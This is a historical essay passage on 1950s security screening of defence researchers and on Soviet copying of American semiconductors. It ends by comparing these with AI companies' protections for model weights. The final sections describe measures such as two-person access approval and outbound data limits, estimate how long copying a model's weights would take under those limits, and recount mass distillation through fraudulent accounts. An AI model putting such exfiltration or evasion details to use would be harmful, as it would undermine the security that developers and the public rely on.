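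The laboratories had just over 4,000 staff in early 1952, including about 1,300 scientists and engineers, according to *Physics in the Signal Corps* (Zahl, 1952). The 42 suspensions thus affected about 1% of the staff, or around 3% of the scientists and engineers if nearly all of those suspended belonged to that group. Monmouth Timeline reports that 39 of the 42 were Jewish, and that observers at the time blamed anti-Semitism at the base.

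Neither the Army nor McCarthy found a spy. The Army did have reason to worry about Aaron Coleman, a radar engineer and former classmate of Rosenberg's. In 1946 a guard caught him leaving with secret documents, and a search of his room turned up 43 more papers, many with classification markings, as TIME reported. Coleman said he had taken them home to study. Taking the documents was a good reason to discipline an engineer, and a much better one than attending a benefit rally.

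### General Electric's own rule

A company could also go further than the government required. On December 9, 1953, General Electric, which ran Hanford and the Knolls laboratory for the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted a policy on Communists and saboteurs. The policy also called for suspending and then dismissing any employee who refused to answer a congressional committee's questions about communism by invoking the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to testify against oneself.

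TIME's *G.E. v. the Reds* reports that General Electric suspended 17 people with pay. They had 90 days to answer the questions or get the government to vouch for them. The rule applied whether or not an employee worked with secrets, so someone could lose a job that didn't require a clearance. A witness might also have refused to testify to avoid naming friends, since anyone who answered some questions could lose the right to refuse others.

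General Electric had several possible motives. McCarthy was investigating its Schenectady plant, and the company wanted to avoid bad publicity and protect its military business. It also disliked the United Electrical Workers, a militant left-wing union that represented many of its employees. *United Electrical Radio & M. Wkrs. v. General Elec. Co* (McLaughlin, 1954) records a lawsuit by the union and a dismissed member named Nelson. They argued that the policy broke the company's contract with the union, and the dispute was still before an appeals court in 1956.

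Refusing to testify did not always end a career in industry. In 1954 an arbitrator considered the case of a union member whom the J. H. Day Company had dismissed for refusing to answer an Ohio committee. According to the law review note *Right of Employer of Discharge Employer Who Refuses to Testify*, the arbitrator found no just cause for the dismissal and awarded the worker back pay and his job, provided he could get a security clearance. This was more sensible than General Electric's arrangement, because it let the people responsible for secrets decide who could have access to them.

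### Real spies and false alarms

The fear of spies was reasonable. During the war Rosenberg's group had passed thousands of pages of secret documents on military electronics to the Soviet Union, and two of its members, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, had moved from the Signal Corps to Western Electric. Political checks led the Army to dismiss Rosenberg in 1945, after it learned that he had been a Communist Party member, but he had already done much of the damage.

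Some of the accusations against Greene's acquaintances were also well founded. The government had named Nathan Gregory Silvermaster and William Ullman as Soviet agents, and decoded Soviet telegrams that it released in 1995 support this. Greene knew Silvermaster, who had been his first wife's superior at the Department of Agriculture. Investigators had good reason to question the manager of a rocket-launcher project who knew two Soviet agents and several Soviet officers. But ERCO's witnesses gave a plausible explanation for his contact with the officers, and the first review board, which had heard much of the same evidence, cleared him.

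By 1953, political associations from the 1940s were a poor way to find spies. Many Americans had joined left-wing groups when the Soviet Union was an ally, and very few of them had spied. Suppose that 30 of the three million people in the industrial programme were spies, and that a test caught 27 of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 30,000 innocent people, more than a thousand for every spy it caught. These numbers are invented, but any test of a large group for something rare has this problem. A fair hearing therefore helps security as well as the employee, because clearing innocent people lets investigators spend more time on the real suspects.

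The physicist Edward Condon is a prominent example of how a company could lose a research director over a security clearance. He became director of research at Corning Glass Works in 1951, after years of attacks from the House Un-American Activities Committee. A regional board cleared him in July 1954, but the Secretary of the Navy suspended the clearance that October, and Condon gave up his post before the end of the year. The historian Jessica Wang argues in *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) that such investigations damaged careers and pushed scientists out of public politics. Many scientists had campaigned openly for civilian control of atomic energy after the war, but as the pressure grew, their leaders increasingly turned to quiet lobbying.

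It is harder to say how much research the country lost. Phelps warned that cases like Fort Monmouth could seriously hamper defence research, and ERCO's president called losing Greene "a serious blow to company operations". Both men were arguing on behalf of the accused, but ERCO did lose its chief engineer, who then spent years doing architectural drawing. The effect on recruitment is hardest to measure, because there are no files on young physicists who avoided military work for fear of an investigation. Bell Labs and other contractors still hired many excellent scientists in these years, so the deterrent cannot have been overwhelming.

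### Screening at AI companies

After the Greene case, Eisenhower's White House issued the order *Safeguarding Classified Information Within Industry* (1960). An amended version still applies to contractors' employees, including those at AI companies. Before a company can do classified work, it also needs its own facility clearance, like the one Anthropic obtained, and its top manager must hold a personal clearance. When OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, it said that cleared employees would remain involved in running its models on classified networks.

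Most researchers at frontier AI companies do not need a clearance, because their work is not classified. The companies restrict access for their own reasons, mainly to protect their model weights and training methods from theft. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* described more than 100 security measures. A second person must approve an employee's access to the weights of a protected model. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weight files are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, and security staff might notice.

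OpenAI has limited what its employees can discuss as well as which files they can open. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that employees working on its o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection, used fingerprint scans to control access to certain rooms, and had increased its vetting of staff. The wartime rule similarly limited scientists to the information their own task required. Both restrictions probably kept people from helping with problems they did not know about.

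Espionage is a real risk at AI companies too. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding, a Chinese citizen, had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. He joined Google in 2019 and began copying the files in 2022, so even a thorough check when Google hired him might have found nothing. Monitoring what employees copy would have had a better chance of stopping him, and it applies equally to all employees, whatever their nationality or politics.

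An employee who loses a job through a company's own screening has fewer formal protections than a contractor who loses a clearance. Eisenhower's order does not cover the company's decision, so the employee may get no statement of reasons and no hearing. Discrimination law offers some protection, because American employers generally cannot reject a permanent resident for not being a citizen unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas have much less protection, and many AI researchers begin their American careers on these visas.

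### Researchers from abroad

Only American citizens can get a full security clearance. A foreigner with a rare skill can sometimes get limited access, but not to Top Secret information. Companies in the 1950s had to follow similar rules, as Bell Labs did at its 1951 transistor symposium. But the leading AI companies depend much more on immigrants than ERCO depended on people with left-wing friends.

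*Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the think tank MacroPolo, estimates where AI researchers come from, using papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the researchers at American universities and companies, 37% had taken their first degree in the United States, 38% in China and the remaining quarter in other countries. So about 63% probably grew up abroad, though the place of a first degree is only a rough guide.

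The share without American citizenship is lower, because many immigrants become citizens. A rule that admitted only citizens would exclude 42% of these researchers if a third of the 63% had become citizens, and 21% if two-thirds had. A reasonable guess is that between a fifth and two-fifths of leading AI researchers in the United States could not get a full clearance. Individual teams could lose a much larger share. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that all 11 researchers Meta first announced for its new superintelligence laboratory were immigrants, and that seven were born in China.

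Export controls would affect somewhat fewer people, because they normally treat permanent residents like citizens. But they can take effect overnight, as the directive of June 12, 2026, did for Anthropic's foreign employees, and researchers who cannot use a model can do little to improve it or make it safer.

Foreign researchers can also leave if they feel unwelcome. The physicist Yao Shunyu moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025, and wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China accounted for about 40% of his reasons. One departure is weak evidence, and most Chinese researchers have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still working in the United States. But they stayed under rules that let nearly all of them work on the main models. A citizenship requirement for one classified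 project would not change that. Requiring citizenship to work on a company's main models, however, would force many of them to change jobs, and some would probably take their knowledge to a laboratory abroad.

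## How American semiconductor knowledge reached the Soviet Union

Soviet engineers learned a great deal about American semiconductors without espionage. They read American journals, bought American devices and machines, and copied what they bought. Some worked for two American engineers who had fled to the Soviet Union. Espionage added to what they learned, especially in the 1970s, when Soviet intelligence agencies collected Western technology on a large scale.

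### The first Soviet transistors

Soviet physicists learned of the transistor from the *New York Times* and the *Physical Review* of July 1948. According to Stafeev's history of early Soviet semiconductor research, *Начальные этапы становления полупроводниковой электроники в СССР* (2010), three laboratories then began working on point-contact transistors. In one of them, Alexander Krasilov's group, which was already making crystal detectors for radar, started its transistor research early in 1949 as the diploma project of a student, Susanna Madoyan. A Russian magazine article on electronics.ru dates the first Soviet point-contact transistor to the same year, so it was presumably hers.

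Madoyan's device may not have been the first Soviet transistor. In December 1951 an official commission credited a different laboratory, the Lebedev Physical Institute in Moscow, as the first in the country to achieve transistor action and build working models. Krasilov himself signed the commission's report. Madoyan's device may have worked too briefly to count, or Krasilov may have been generous because the report also recommended a joint project between the institute and his own group.

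The Bell papers gave Krasilov's group an arrangement to try, an explanation based on holes and, perhaps most usefully, the knowledge that the arrangement worked. Soviet scientists already knew much of the rest. Oleg Losev had amplified radio signals with a crystal in the early 1920s. In 1938 Boris Davydov published a theory of how current crosses the boundary between two kinds of semiconductor. His colleagues largely forgot the theory because it did not fit the devices of the time, but Stafeev writes that William Shockley's 1949 theory gave similar results. According to the magazine article, two Soviet physicists observed a related effect in the 1940s without understanding it, much as the Purdue group did.

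Soviet laboratories lacked good germanium and had to grow their own crystals until 1953, when a state institute for rare metals began delivering good but small ones.

They also lacked official support. The semiconductor engineer Yury Nosov, writing in the same magazine (electronics.ru), says the Soviet transistor programme lost two or three years because no ministry or leader was responsible for semiconductors. He thinks officials finally gave their support because of the American radio engineers' special issue on transistors, which he dates to October 1952 (it came out in November). The government founded its first semiconductor institute, NII-35, in June 1953. Nosov probably overstates the journal's influence a little, because the government had already ordered four laboratories to develop junction transistors in September 1952. A Leningrad laboratory made its first junction transistors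 in May 1953, three years after Bell.

### Barr and Sarant

Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, who had belonged to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring, took their knowledge to the Soviet Union in person. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Joel Barr, aka Iosif Veniaminovich Berg*, the military contractor Sperry Gyroscope fired Barr after the war when it learned that he was a Communist. He moved to Paris and then to Prague, where Sarant joined him. Barr became Joseph Berg, supposedly from Johannesburg, and Sarant became Philip Staros. *Integral Memory Cubes* (2014), by their former colleagues Lashevsky, Havkin and Lavrentyev, says the two men reached the Soviet Union in 1956 and set up a laboratory.

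In Leningrad, Staros ran a design bureau that built a small control computer and compact memory blocks. This made him useful to Alexander Shokin, the head of the Soviet electronics industry, who wanted Nikita Khrushchev to approve a large microelectronics centre near Moscow. According to Malashevich and Malashevich's *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, Shokin arranged for Khrushchev to visit the bureau on May 4, 1962, and held a rehearsal the day before. Staros showed Khrushchev the computer and a tiny radio receiver, and Shokin presented his plan. Khrushchev approved the centre that August. Its site became the town of Zelenograd, and by early 1971 the centre employed 12,800 people.

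People disagree about how much credit the two Americans deserve. Gus Weiss, a White House technology policy official, claimed in *Duping the Soviets* (1996) that former members of the Rosenberg network had set up the modern Soviet microelectronics industry. Malashevich and Malashevich, who both worked in Zelenograd, reject this and credit Shokin and several Soviet engineers. They point out that Sarant had stopped working as an electrical engineer in 1946, before anyone had made a transistor. Staros became Zelenograd's deputy director for science but lost the post in 1964, after rarely turning up. V. S. Sergeev, who directed one of Zelenograd's first institutes, put the Americans' technical influence at "zero".

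That judgment seems too harsh. Another director, I. N. Bukreev, also mocked Staros's admirers, but he recalled that in 1963 Staros's bureau gave his institute four machines for depositing thin films. Waiting for Zelenograd to build its own would have taken two or three years. Barr and Sarant could hardly have brought transistor secrets with them, but they contributed useful equipment and a demonstration that impressed Khrushchev. Physics Today's *The American connection to Soviet microelectronics* says there were virtually no other cases of Western scientists or engineers emigrating to work on Soviet military research.

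### "Copy it"

Texas Instruments announced its SN51 series of integrated circuits in October 1961, and early ones sold for more than $400 each. CPU Shack's *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) quotes the historian Chris Miller's account of how one reached Moscow. Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor expert, brought it home in his luggage after a year of study in Pennsylvania. Shokin examined it under a microscope and told Malin and his colleagues to copy it "one-for-one" in three months.

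About 250 people in Malin's department at NII-35 worked on copying the circuit. They opened its case, copied the pattern of transistors and resistors under a microscope, and examined the different regions of the silicon. They then made working drawings, which was easier than the work that followed.

Texas Instruments used the planar process, in which a factory transfers a series of patterns onto a flat slice of silicon with light and chemicals. The process took more than 300 operations, and studying a finished circuit revealed little about how to carry them out, so Malin's team had to master them all from scratch. Setting up pilot production took until 1965, and regular production began in 1969, seven years after Texas Instruments had started. By 1970 several Soviet factories could make a newer and much more useful kind of circuit, but the SN51 copies stayed in production until 1991.

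Some Soviet designs were original. In 1962, Yuri Osokin's plant in Riga began producing a germanium integrated circuit that he had designed, though germanium turned out to be the wrong material.

### What the Farewell documents revealed

As relations between the superpowers improved in the early 1970s, Soviet specialists could visit American companies more often. Weiss recalls a delegation of leading Soviet computer and electronics experts who got visas to visit a small maker of digital watches on Long Island. Three days before arriving, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor company to the trip, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

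American officials had only suspicions until 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on how the Soviets collected Western technology. The French called him Farewell. The documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB branch that collected technology abroad, and showed what the branch had obtained and what it still wanted.

The CIA described the Soviet effort in a 1982 report to Congress but gave few details. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer And National Security Issues* (1982), the agency expected Soviet buyers and spies to seek complete industrial processes for microelectronics. An update, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), gave far more figures. The update does not name the agency that wrote it, but Robert Gates,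 the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted that it was the CIA. He wrote "You may find the graphics and style familiar" in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, which he sent with a copy of the update.

In one of the two programmes the 1985 report describes, Soviet weapons designers asked for particular documents or devices, and a powerful commission set aside money and assigned the requests to the KGB, military intelligence and other organisations. From 1976 to 1980 these organisations fully met more than 3,500 requests, about half of them for the electronics and communications industries. They collected roughly 100,000 documents a year, about 90% of them unclassified, but spies supplied around 90% of the material that Soviet officials considered most significant.

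Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor and kept most of the part number, calling theirs the KR580IK80A. They also copied a family of Texas Instruments circuits, which they had used in nuclear and conventional weapons since the mid-1970s.

The other programme bought machines in bulk for Soviet factories. Western countries coordinated bans on strategic exports through a committee called COCOM. To get around these bans, Soviet buyers often used traders who set up dummy companies and falsified export licences. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, had more than 75 companies at one time. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven American VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

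Over about ten years, Soviet buyers acquired more than 2,500 major machines for making microelectronics. In a single year in the early 1970s, they illegally obtained 30 machines for growing crystals and 99 furnaces for adding impurities to silicon. According to the report, this equipment cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985.

### How far to trust the figures

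The CIA and the Pentagon wanted stricter export controls and more counterintelligence, and alarming figures helped their case. The evidence also came from Soviet officials who had their own reasons to exaggerate. These officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved five years of radar work. The 1985 report acknowledges that Soviet managers tended to inflate such savings, but still calls the totals conservative. It also says that virtually every Soviet military research project benefited from Western technology, which could include a project whose engineers had found one useful article. In a secret paper, the CIA called the harm to Western security "difficult-to-measure, but identifiable".

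The success rates also differ. Weiss says Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests, while the 1985 report says all the agencies together met about a third each year. Both figures may be right, because unmet requests stayed open and Line X was only one part of the effort.

Weiss also had a stake in the story he tells, because in January 1982 he proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply Line X with products designed to fail. He writes that altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and that the Soviets never discovered the operation. He also argued that discovery would have done no harm, since Soviet engineers would then have distrusted everything Line X gave them.

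### Why possession did not bring parity

Know-how was as hard to transfer within the Soviet Union as it had been between Bell Labs and its licensees. Nosov describes how engineers from the research institutes spent months at new factories, teaching each process in person. Much of what they taught was closer to art, or even shamanism, than to written instructions. Malin's team had only the finished circuit to work from and could not visit the factory to ask questions, as a Texas Instruments engineer could at Bell.

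Malashevich and Malashevich say exact copies were impossible because Soviet materials and equipment differed from American ones. Before 1980, the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, mostly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. After these countries restricted sales, it kept buying silicon through illegal traders.

Even with the right materials, a factory could have a poor yield, the share of its chips that work. Suppose that a chip needs 300 operations and that a mistake in any of them ruins it. If each operation succeeds with probability *p*, the yield is

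p³⁰⁰.

If making a chip takes about 300 operations, a factory that gets each one right 99.9% of the time has a yield of about 74%. At 99%, the yield falls to about 5%, so the factory has to process fifteen times as much silicon for the same number of working chips. Mistakes in a real factory are less independent than this calculation assumes, but it shows why two factories with the same drawings could have very different costs.

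Copying also takes time, during which the original manufacturer develops newer chips. Intel's memory chips grew from about 4,000 bits in 1974 to about 64,000 in 1979. A factory that took five years to copy each generation perfectly would have been making 4,000-bit chips in 1979, with a sixteenth of the capacity of Intel's latest. Faster copying could narrow this gap but never close it. The CIA's analysts expected copying to become slower as chips reached hundreds of thousands of connections.

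Estimates of the lag vary widely. Malashevich and Malashevich put it at zero to three years until 1980, and say that Zelenograd brought out a 64,000-bit chip at about the same time as Intel. But they compare new designs, and concede that Soviet factories made far fewer chips. Nosov ridicules memoirs by former managers for reporting one victory after another without a proper comparison with the West. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, who wrote in 1994 that Soviet computers and microelectronics had been 15 years behind. The CIA's estimate of four to six years is in between, and probably describes manufacturing technology better than it does finished computers.

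### Whether openness armed an adversary

American openness clearly helped the Soviet military. News of the transistor prompted Soviet laboratories to start work in 1948, and later publications helped persuade officials to fund this work. If the transistor had stayed secret, Soviet physicists might have invented it themselves, but the government would probably have taken even longer to support them.

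A lead in technology did not fully protect the United States, because a weapon can work well with old chips. A copied circuit that was six years out of date could still improve a missile. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, Soviet designers generally preferred simpler weapons that had not strained the country's computing abilities.

But the Soviet Union never caught up. The CIA paper forecast that the country would have no supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first American commercial one. In 1988 a Pentagon study still found a sizable American advantage in microelectronics, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*. Miller told Freethink, in remarks carried by Big Think, that the vast American civilian market was critical because it allowed large-scale production and more investment in research. Open publication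 and licensing had helped create that market. The Soviet Union had no comparable market, and its laboratories kept their early transistor results out of the open literature for years. The 1985 report lists excessive secrecy among the main reasons the country depended on Western technology.

The argument that American industry innovated fast enough to stay ahead despite the leaks is fairly convincing for scientific ideas. Classifying more papers would have slowed American engineers too, and even the 1985 report warns that removing documents from public databases could hold back American research. The case for controlling sales of machines is stronger. A crystal-growing machine gave a Soviet factory an ability it could not get from a journal, and blocking an illegal sale did not hinder American researchers.

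### How AI capability travels

Published AI methods can spread much faster than the transistor did. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a paper explaining how the company had trained it by rewarding correct answers. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, for about $30 in computing costs. Reproducing the transistor had required growing germanium first. The knowledge also travelled from China to the United States, whereas semiconductor knowledge had mostly gone from the United States to the Soviet Union.

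DeepSeek also let anyone download R1's weights. OpenAI did the same with two smaller models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. The larger one can run on a single advanced AI chip. People who download such a model get a working product and can train it further for their own purposes.

A company can also learn from a rival's model without having its weights, by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions took a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. After 26 minutes of training on 16 chips, it beat an early OpenAI reasoning model at competition mathematics. The Alibaba model must already have had most of the ability it needed, since a thousand examples could not have taught it that much mathematics.

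Some companies apparently do this on a far larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

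Like the CIA in the 1980s, Anthropic had an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports stricter export controls on AI chips. The number of exchanges does not measure how much the Chinese models improved. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it had used probably contained some.

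Theft of the weights themselves would be more serious. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a spy stealing them from a leading AI company. The files Linwei Ding took from Google were about its AI chips and the software that coordinates them. But a 2023 leak showed how quickly others can use copied weights. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Programmers were soon running the smaller versions on laptops.

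Copied weights work immediately because they are identical to the originals. A thief needs suitable computers and software that arranges the numbers correctly, but no new factory, pure silicon or 300 manufacturing steps. R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Copying them would take about an hour and a half at a billion bits per second, or about two months if the company limited outgoing data to a million bits per second.

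The thief would still lack the training data, the records of failed experiments and the people who know how to make the next model, and would need many AI chips to serve millions of customers. These gaps matter much less to an intelligence agency that wants to find flaws in an enemy's software this month than to a company that wants to compete for years. If rivals are 6 to 12 months behind, as Anthropic estimated for Mythos, a thief would gain roughly that much time, or more if the stolen model sped up the thief's own research.
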